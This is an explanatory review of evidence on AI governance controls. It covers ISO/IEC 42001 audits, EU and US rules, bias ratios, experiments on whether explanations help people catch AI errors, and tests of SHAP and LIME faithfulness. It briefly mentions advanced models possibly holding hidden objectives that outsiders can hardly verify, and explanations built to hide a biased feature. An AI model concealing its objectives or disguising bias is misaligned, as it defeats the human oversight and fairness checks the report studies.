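# Do AI governance controls work in practice? The evidence on explainability, bias mitigation and data protection

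## What the controls are and what would show that they work

AI governance controls are measures intended to reduce the risks of the AI systems an organisation builds or uses. A lender may have to give reasons when a model turns down a loan. An employer may have to check its hiring software for discrimination, and a hospital may have to keep patients' names out of the data that trains a diagnostic model. Laws, contracts and voluntary standards increasingly require such measures, along with records as proof. The records are fairly easy to inspect, but finding out whether the measures reduced harm is much harder, because that depends on what happens in a deployed system, one whose outputs affect real people.

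Each of the three examples represents a family of controls. Explainability controls give people an account of why a system produced an output. The lender might tell a rejected applicant that a short credit history and two missed payments lowered the score most. The applicant can then dispute a missed payment that was recorded in error, and a loan officer can notice when a score is based on something irrelevant. Both uses depend on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually drove the model's output.

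Bias controls consist of audits and mitigation, which people often confuse. A bias audit measures whether a system's outcomes differ between demographic groups. Bias mitigation changes the data, the model or the decision rule to reduce such a difference. An audit may show that the employer's software passes far fewer women than men, but this doesn't help the women until somebody acts on the result.

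Data protection controls limit which personal data a system takes in, what the organisation may do with them and what the system can reveal. The hospital strips out names because a model can retain pieces of its training data, which a stranger might later recover.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An organisation can run all of these controls through a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews it uses to decide what to do and check that staff have done it. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI in this way, in December 2023. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and a note to the definition adds that controls "may not always exert the intended or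 assumed modifying effect."

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Clause 4 requires the organisation to determine its role, such as building, selling or using AI systems, and to decide which of its activities the management system will cover. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning duties. Clause 6 covers planning, clause 7 covers resources, competence and documents, and clause 8 covers carrying out the plans. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews. Clause 10 requires the organisation to correct nonconformities, the auditors' term for failures to meet a requirement.

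Clause 6 sets out most of the process for choosing controls. The employer with the hiring software would first set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It would then assess what could go wrong for itself, for individuals and for society, and how likely that is, and choose controls to deal with those risks. Next it would check that it hadn't left out any necessary controls by comparing its choice with Annex A, a reference list that *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes as containing thirty-eight controls under nine objectives. It would then produce a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Management would approve the plan for treating the risks and formally accept whatever risk remains.

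This leaves the organisation considerable freedom. The standard allows it to exclude a control if it can justify doing so, and to add others of its own. Two employers with the same certificate can therefore run different controls, against different thresholds, over different parts of their business. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, an auditor's account of the process, instead describes certification as requiring compliance with all 38 controls.

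Certification takes two audits. Stage 1 usually lasts a day or two, according to Sigman, and the auditor reviews the design of the management system, mainly its policies and documents. Stage 2 takes one to three weeks. The auditor interviews staff, watches processes and collects evidence that the organisation does what its documents describe. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, bases the length of the audit on the number of employees involved with AI, then adjusts it for factors such as complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on outside suppliers. The certificate lasts three years. Shorter surveillance audits in the second and third years cover a sample of the Annex A controls.

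The quality of the auditor matters too. An accreditor reviews a certification body before accrediting it, which includes watching it conduct an audit, whereas anyone can issue an unaccredited certificate. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be certified before the final standard came out. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard with extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

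The auditor examines the organisation throughout. An auditor could establish that the employer has a procedure for testing its hiring software for bias, that staff ran the test in March and that managers discussed the result, without feeding a single résumé into the software. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for adding technical assurance to such audits where AI controls physical machines, likewise states that conformity with the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system.

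The standard's definition of performance covers the results of using AI systems as well as those of the management system, and clause 9 requires monitoring and measurement. But the organisation largely sets its own targets. ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out planned activities and achieves planned results, so an employer that planned modestly can be fully effective. A certifier's claim to check that controls are effective is best understood in this sense.

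### Which laws require controls, and from when

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law that makes controls compulsory, and its main duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) lists the duties in Articles 9 to 15: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Much of the wording is open to interpretation. For example, Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness, which someone has to turn into numbers before a system can pass or fail.

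None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. CMS, a law firm, attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The new dates, listed in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, depend on whether a system stands alone or forms part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. The amendment also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says these bans apply from December 2026.

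| Date | What applies under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on prohibited practices; AI literacy rules |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | Added bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education and essential services |
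| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |

Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, nobody can yet observe their effects. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not automatically mean compliance with the Act, since the standard is not a technical specification for individual systems.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, so it has a much longer record. It requires a legal basis for using personal data, limits use to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and requires an impact assessment when the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Data protection and bias control can conflict, because an employer cannot easily measure differences between ethnic groups without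 data on ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for some processing used to detect bias, which eases this conflict a little.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and state and city rules keep changing. New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It still requires disclosure and record-keeping, but it drops the annual impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.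 People who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct wrong data about themselves and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. They will not be able to sue. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law and that it exempts many likely users of such systems.

### The chain from requirement to harm

A written rule does not by itself give a person a fair hearing. Six things have to happen for a control to reduce harm, and the hiring software illustrates each of them.

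1. **Required.** A law, contract or company policy obliges the employer to check whether the software treats groups differently. A rule can fail here by exempting the tool, or by never taking effect, as in Colorado.
2. **Adopted.** The employer takes on the duty: it writes a procedure, names someone responsible and sets aside money.
3. **Carried out.** Somebody runs the check, on data from real applicants, and does it again when the software changes.
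4. **Changes the model or its use.** The employer retrains the model, moves the cut-off score or stops using the software for some jobs.
5. **Changes decisions.** Different people get interviews. This does not follow automatically, since recruiters may overrule the new recommendations or may have ignored the old ones.
6. **Reduces harm.** Fewer people lose a chance of work because of their group, and no comparable harm appears somewhere else.

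Losses compound across the five steps from requirement to reduced harm, so each step can look respectable when studied alone even if few employers complete them all. Suppose a law covers 100 employers and seven in ten of those remaining get through each step. About 17 employers (100 × 0.7⁵) would complete all five.

The chain is a simplification. A company can adopt a control that no law requires. A control can also work by deterrence, as when an employer who expects to publish an audit buys better software, and the audit then finds nothing to correct. The chain also has to be adapted for explainability and data protection. An explanation usually doesn't change the model, so it has to work at the fourth step, by changing how people use the output. In data protection, the "decision" that matters is often whether the system discloses someone's personal details.

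Most studies observe only one or two of these steps. A count of published audits shows whether employers carried out a duty, but not who got hired. Laboratory experiments can show that explanations change people's decisions, though usually in invented cases where nobody stands to lose anything. Tests of a corrected model show that its outputs changed, but they end before any recruiter sees those outputs. Each kind of study provides useful evidence about its own step, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence about the last step.

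Rules can build in that mistake. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that governance instruments treat documented risk management and conformity assessment as evidence of properties that outsiders can hardly verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives in advanced models. Discrimination in hiring is easier to measure than a hidden objective, so the criticism applies only in part, but in both cases the rules accept an early step in place of a late one. As a remedy, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes writing down for each harm how it comes about, where in that sequence the rule intervenes and what evidence would distinguish between rival explanations.

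Documentation can also become outdated, even when every earlier step has succeeded. Paul and Nandy give the example of a financial advice chatbot that passes its assessment at launch. Three weeks later, the company updates the source material for the chatbot's answers, and the share of answers with made-up content rises from 4% to 9%. The model has not changed, so nothing triggers a new assessment. The example is hypothetical, but the mechanism is ordinary, because the results of a one-time control describe the system only as it was that day.

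### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The usual outcome measure for bias is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the process selects. If software passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45, and the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

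Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidance, federal agencies generally regard a group's rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The software's ratio of 0.75 is below this 0.8 threshold. It would have had to pass 48 women to meet it.

With small numbers, a ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance, so researchers commonly add a second condition, that the difference be statistically significant. The difference in the example is just significant. If the software treated both groups alike, a gap of 15 points or more between two groups of 100 would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. If it had passed 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Here, "adverse impact" means that both conditions hold.

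The ratio can miss large differences in rejection rates. Software that passes 95% of men and 85% of women scores 0.89, which is above the threshold, yet it rejects women at three times the rate of men. The ratio also does not account for who was qualified, so it cannot by itself show whether a gap comes from a biased tool or from differences between the applicants. Its great merit is that it has a threshold. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of existing measures for AI ethics, finds that the field generally lacks clear criteria for what level of a measurement indicates a hazard or how serious that hazard is.

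The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which employers have used for nearly fifty years. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that act in workplaces, had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring even if the guidelines are rescinded, because they could still be liable for practices that look neutral but fall harder on one group. The ratio can still be used as a measurement, whatever courts decide about the rule.

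### Compared with what?

Suppose the employer responds to the 0.75 ratio by retraining the model, and a year later the software passes 60 of 100 men and 51 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.85. The retraining may not explain the whole improvement. The employer may also have advertised in new places or recruited for different jobs, and the ratio could have risen anyway. The effect of a control is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, and nobody observes the second directly.

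Researchers have to construct a comparison between hiring with the old software and hiring with the new version. They can run both models on the same applicants, which isolates the change in the software's output but does not show how recruiters respond. They can also randomly assign vacancies to one version or the other and track who gets hired. If an employer will not allow random assignment, they can compare it with similar employers that did not change their software, but the reliability of the result depends on how similar the employers are.

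A second comparison is between the software and the recruiters it replaced. If the recruiters used to pass 60 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, their impact ratio was 0.60. The software, at 0.75, would fail the four-fifths rule but still be an improvement for the women who applied. This comparison also matters for judging controls, because an employer can comply with a strict control by dropping the software and going back to recruiters. Employers can make the comparison only if they kept selection records before they bought the software.

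## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a system's mistakes

Duties to explain an AI system's outputs depend on the assumption that a person who sees the reasons for an output will reject it when the reasons are bad. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately." According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers of medical AI to let clinicians review a model's logic. Researchers have tested the assumption in dozens of experiments.

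### Why good and bad advice need separate scores

In the standard experiment, all participants do the same task with the same advice from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also sees an explanation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept correct advice and how often they overrule wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance.

A single accuracy score can hide overreliance. Suppose reviewers check 400 loan files, and the system is right about 300 of them. Without explanations, the reviewers accept 80% of the correct advice and overrule 40% of the wrong advice, so they get 240 + 40 = 280 files right. Now suppose explanations make them 10 percentage points more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it is right or wrong. They then get 270 + 30 = 300 files right. Their accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but they catch only 30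 of the system's mistakes instead of 40.

More generally, when there are only two options, accuracy is p·a + (1 − p)·o, where p is the share of cases the system gets right, a is the share of correct advice people accept, and o is the share of wrong advice they overrule. If explanations raise acceptance of all advice by d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1)·d, so it rises whenever the system is right more than half the time. With a system that is right in only 40% of cases, the same 10-point shift would lower accuracy by 2 points. If a duty to explain is meant to help people catch faults, the explanations have to raise o, and higher average accuracy doesn't show that they have.

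### Car buyers, medical students and clinicians

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, applied this design to used cars. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose listings so that this advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

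People who saw a written explanation accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people who did not. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for people without an explanation, a difference well within chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 points, all of it from greater acceptance of correct advice. Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, so the overruling figure is imprecise, and the margin of error for the rate with explanations runs from roughly 32% to 44%. Explanations may have helped people catch a few more errors, but a large improvement is unlikely.

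Some participants also saw the model's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. This reduced the rate at which people overruled wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The drop came from listings where the two assessments agreed, on which the rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. People evidently took agreement as confirmation that the advice was correct, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement had no bearing on this. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference.

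Explanations of wrong advice did more damage in a medical experiment. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 257 medical students in China 15 prescribing questions each, with advice from another OpenAI model that was right 73% of the time. The students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, before and after seeing the advice, and earned more for putting weight on the right one. When the advice was correct, explanations raised the average weight on the right drug from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%. Because the advice was usually correct, explanations raised the average by 3.3 points overall.

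The students who lost most had chosen the right drug before the model gave them wrong advice. Afterwards, they put 35.7% of their weight on the right drug if the advice came without an explanation, and 21.3% if it came with one. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the fluency of language models, which produce equally persuasive medical reasoning for right and wrong conclusions. Readers take persuasive reasoning as a sign that the answer is right, which might be reasonable with a human colleague.

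Khanna and colleagues also found that showing the model's uncertainty, for example "70% drug B, 30% drug A", did not protect the students. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered their scores by 6.6 points in this format and by 3.1 points when the model named a single drug. The researchers conclude that showing probabilities increases the harm, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference between the two effects is about as large as its standard error.

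In both experiments the system made ordinary mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested a model with a systematic bias, which is closer to what regulators worry about. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some of the AI advice they received came from a standard model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

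The explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. For a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in an elderly patient. This should be a favourable test for explanations, since the flaw was visible in the heatmap.

Working alone, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised that by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps recovered about 2 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have a moderate benefit, but the result is evidence against the idea that a visible explanation cancels out a model's bias. Jabbour, quoted by Malcom and Smith, points out that clinicians first have to understand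 what the explanation means.

### What the averages across experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. However, this analysis mostly compares different experiments, which also differed in many other ways.

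*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) made a stricter comparison by including only studies that randomly assigned people to different kinds of support. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. In the used-car experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, an effect of that size would be about one percentage point.

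Even that small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was no longer statistically significant. Haag's measure also combines cases where the advice was correct with cases where it was wrong, so part of the gain could come from people deferring more to the system, as they did in the used-car and medical experiments.

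Explanations did improve performance in some experiments. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that, in a manufacturing task, experts who saw heatmaps alongside the AI's output had a median error rate about one-fifth that of experts who saw only the output. An account of when explanations work has to cover both this result and the disappointing ones.

### When explanations do help

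Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Accepting takes no effort, so people will check only if checking is easy enough, or the stakes are high enough, to make it worthwhile. An explanation shouldn't reduce overreliance if checking it takes as long as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments used explanations of this kind. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

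They tested the idea with 731 people who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, as in the earlier work. On harder mazes they reduced it, because following a suggested path was much less work than finding one. Overreliance fell further when the explanations were easier to read, and it also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

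Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose a stricter condition, that an explanation helps only if it lets the person verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. A list of the factors behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend doesn't, because it shows how the model reached the prediction but not whether the prediction is correct. On this view, whether the explanation is true of the model hardly matters for the decision. Using a simple model that people can read directly, as Amsterdam did to screen welfare applications, shouldn't help much either. Fok and Weld report that earlier studies found no significant difference in people's decisions between such models and complex ones explained after the fact.

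Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies as evidence. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. The combination failed to beat the better of the two in 21 of these tasks, and in the remaining three it succeeded both with and without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Four of the five tasks with verifiable answers also involved answering questions, where a quoted passage or a good argument can be enough to establish the answer. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers classified the explanations before running the experiments.

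Both accounts fit the used-car result. A buyer can confirm that a car has high mileage, as the explanation states, and still not know whether the price is fair. Mishra and colleagues favour the verifiability account for this reason. But they paid participants a fixed fee whatever their answers, so participants had little to gain from careful checking, which fits the cost account. The medical students earned more for accuracy, and explanations still misled them, which suggests that incentives don't help much when an explanation contains nothing to check. The manufacturing result fits both accounts if the heatmaps directed experts to a spot they could inspect themselves.

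The result for the clinicians' heatmaps is harder to account for. Fok and Weld allow that an explanation can occasionally help by exposing an obvious flaw in the model's reasoning, so that the person knows to disregard the advice. The heatmaps prevented few misdiagnoses, even though highlighting bone density in a search for pneumonia looks like such a flaw. Perhaps it was not obvious to busy clinicians. Even those who noticed it would have had to make the diagnosis unaided, so the heatmap saved them no work.

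Neither account by itself explains why explanations sometimes make people worse at resisting wrong advice, because an explanation that nobody can check should merely fail to help. Explanations probably do harm by raising trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. Even when the model was wrong, the medical students who saw explanations revised their answers as if it were 79% accurate, well above its true accuracy of 73%. If an explanation raises trust without making the advice easier to check, people can be expected to rely on wrong advice more often.

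Explanations may help more when people also learn the correct answer after each case, because without that feedback they can't find out when to believe the explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but when they had both explanations and feedback, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better.

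The second figure comes from only 24 results, and its credible interval includes zero. No study varied the feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the result. Feedback is also scarce in many settings that governance rules cover. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and an employer rarely hears how a rejected candidate performed elsewhere.

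### Human review as a safeguard

Rules often require a person to oversee a system or reconsider its decisions, with or without an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI advice did, on average, 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment described by Vaccaro and colleagues, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. With the same kind of interface, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, review works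 best where reviewers are more accurate than the system, but organisations often adopt a system because it is more accurate than the reviewers.

In the used-car experiment, participants overruled correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they introduced about two errors for each one they removed. They rejected about 39% of wrong advice and 28% of correct advice, so they were not overruling at random. But a reviewer has to be more discerning than that to improve on a system that is right three times out of four.

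Whether people catch a system's mistakes also depends on how much they trust it. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors worked through 30 invented cases with a simulated AI and reported their trust in it after each one. They switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise.

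Srinivasan and Thomason responded by having the system give reasons why its advice might be wrong when people's trust was high, and reasons in favour of it when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance, which includes both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, by up to 38%. The result is promising for explanations that give reasons against the advice, but the method needs people to report their trust after every case, and the researchers could not reliably infer trust from behaviour alone.

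Making people slow down involves a similar trade-off. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) delayed the AI's advice and showed it only selectively. People accepted fewer of its wrong answers but disregarded its correct ones more often.

Explanations can help reviewers catch mistakes only if reviewers read them. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes a loan-approval experiment in which participants acted as lending officers and considered real requests for $10,000. They often chose not to find out why the system had rated one borrower as riskier than another. A bank could therefore comply fully with a duty to make explanations available to its staff and still find that few of them read the explanations.

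### Explanations for the person affected

An applicant has different uses for an explanation than the staff member handling the application. Under the GDPR, when an organisation makes a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. In most such cases, they can also ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

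The restriction to fully automated decisions leaves a potentially large loophole, because a lender could have an employee approve every output. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. People in the experiments readily followed advice, so a purely formal human sign-off would offer applicants little protection.

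In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

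US credit law has required reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to know which agency supplied it, get a free copy and dispute errors. The reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on the rules allows a notice to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too short. An American applicant may therefore learn less than an Austrian customer, who should now be able to find out what would have changed the result.

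Evidence that these rights help the people who hold them is thin. The experiments above tested people making decisions about invented cases, other people's loans or cars for sale. None tested people who had been refused something themselves, so we don't know how many of them read the reasons, understand them, dispute them or get a decision changed. Court rulings establish what a company must provide to someone who asks, but the customer in the Austrian case had to go through the courts to pursue her request, and few people would do that over a €10 phone contract.

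Fok and Weld developed their account for decision-makers, but it gives some reason to think that explanations could help applicants correct false data more than they have helped reviewers. An applicant who learns that two missed payments counted against them can compare this with their own bank statements. Explanations would help much less if someone's short credit history is recorded accurately but is a poor predictor of whether they will repay, because the applicant would have to challenge how the model weighs it.

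A lender could settle much of this by randomly varying the detail in its refusal letters, then counting how many applicants dispute the decision and how many disputes succeed. It would also have to check that the reasons in the letters were the ones behind the model's decisions, since an applicant who corrects a factor the model didn't use will be refused again.

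## Tests of whether explanations and documents match the model

A lender can send every rejected applicant a clear list of reasons that has little to do with how its model reached the decision. Researchers can test such explanations without recruiting participants, by changing an input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They can similarly test a model's documentation by comparing what the developer wrote with what the model does.

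### How LIME and SHAP explain a loan refusal

Many models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow, so developers often use separate software to explain an output afterwards. The two best-known methods are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. Both are feature-attribution methods, which assign each input a number for how much it contributed to a particular output.

Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 70 points and the lender refuses anyone who ends up below 50. The model deducts 30 points for missed payments or a short credit history, but only once if both apply. It deducts another 10 points for a low income. An applicant with all three problems scores 30. The explanation software has no access to these rules and can only enter applicants' data and see the resulting scores.

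SHAP compares the applicant with a reference, here someone with none of the three problems, who scores 70. It divides the 40-point difference among the inputs using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. It adds the problems one at a time, records how far each one lowers the score, and averages the results over every possible order. Low income always lowers the score by 10 points. Missed payments lower it by 30 points if added before the short credit history and by nothing if added after it, so they average 15. The short history also averages 15, for the same reason.

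LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs them through the model and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple formula in which each input has a separate effect. Suppose that, after weighting, each problem is absent from a fifth of the copies, independently of the others. Removing the missed payments raises the score by 30 points, but only in copies without the short history, so the formula gives missed payments an effect of 30 × 1/5 = 6 points. The short history also gets 6 points, and low income gets 10.

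SHAP therefore ranks low income last and LIME ranks it first, but both rankings are correct. SHAP divides up the difference in score between this applicant and the reference applicant, while LIME estimates the effect of small changes to this applicant's data. Neither list shows the applicant how to get the loan. Clearing the missed payments alone would leave the score at 30, and a higher income alone would raise it only to 40. The applicant would have to fix both the missed payments and the short history to reach 60. The EU Court of Justice suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, and these attributions don't do that.

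Two SHAP explanations can also disagree if people choose different reference applicants. If the reference applicant also had a short credit history, SHAP would assign 10 points to low income and none to the missed payments. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of different versions of Shapley values, notes that faithfulness varies significantly between them. LIME generates its copies at random, so a second run can produce different reasons. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), researchers had pointed out by 2018 that LIME's explanations can vary greatly.

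### What the faithfulness tests found

*VARSHAP* (2025) points out that real models have no known correct explanations to check against. Researchers instead replace inputs with neutral values and check whether the output changes most for the inputs that the explanation ranked highest.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) did this for models that detect attacks on computer networks. It measured the correlation between the size of each attribution and the change in the model's score, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Across four datasets, SHAP's average correlation was 0.79 for a random forest and 0.63 for a neural network. LIME's was only 0.28 for the neural network. With versions of both methods adapted to network protocols, SHAP's correlation for the neural network was almost unchanged at 0.62, but LIME's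 fell to −0.07, which made its ranking practically useless for that model.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on many models that fit the same data about equally well, and LIME did slightly better. For models of California house prices, the rank correlations were 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. For models of wine quality, they were only 0.29 and 0.31. The 11 chemical measurements in the wine data tend to move together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model is using. Lenders' data have the same problem, since age, income and length of credit history tend to rise together.

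These tests can be hard to interpret. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that removing the three highest-ranked inputs shifted one model's predictions by nearly the same amount as removing 82 inputs. The model may have relied almost entirely on those three, which would mean the explanations were excellent. But removing almost any three inputs might have had the same effect, in which case the result would not be evidence that the ranking was accurate. Removing three inputs at random would help to distinguish these possibilities.

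Results are weaker for the inner workings of language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, then altered each feature directly to measure its real effect. SHAP's importance scores correlated with the real effects at about 0.26 to 0.28. The direction SHAP gave, up or down, was not significantly related to the true direction. A loan applicant given an explanation this poor would have a rough idea that their credit history mattered, but wouldn't know whether it had helped or hurt them. Credit models usually have far fewer parts, so this result is weak evidence about them.

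In most of these tests, attributions did clearly better than chance, but their quality depended so much on the method, the model and the data that a lender can't rely on results from someone else's system. A developer can also make explanations hide a biased feature, so a harmless-looking explanation doesn't prove that a model is fair.

### Models that people can read

A lender can avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read, such as a short table of points. The explanation is then faithful because it is the calculation itself. If the lender in the example published its deductions, the applicant could work out in a minute that clearing the missed payments wouldn't be enough. Amsterdam's welfare-screening model was also simple enough to read.

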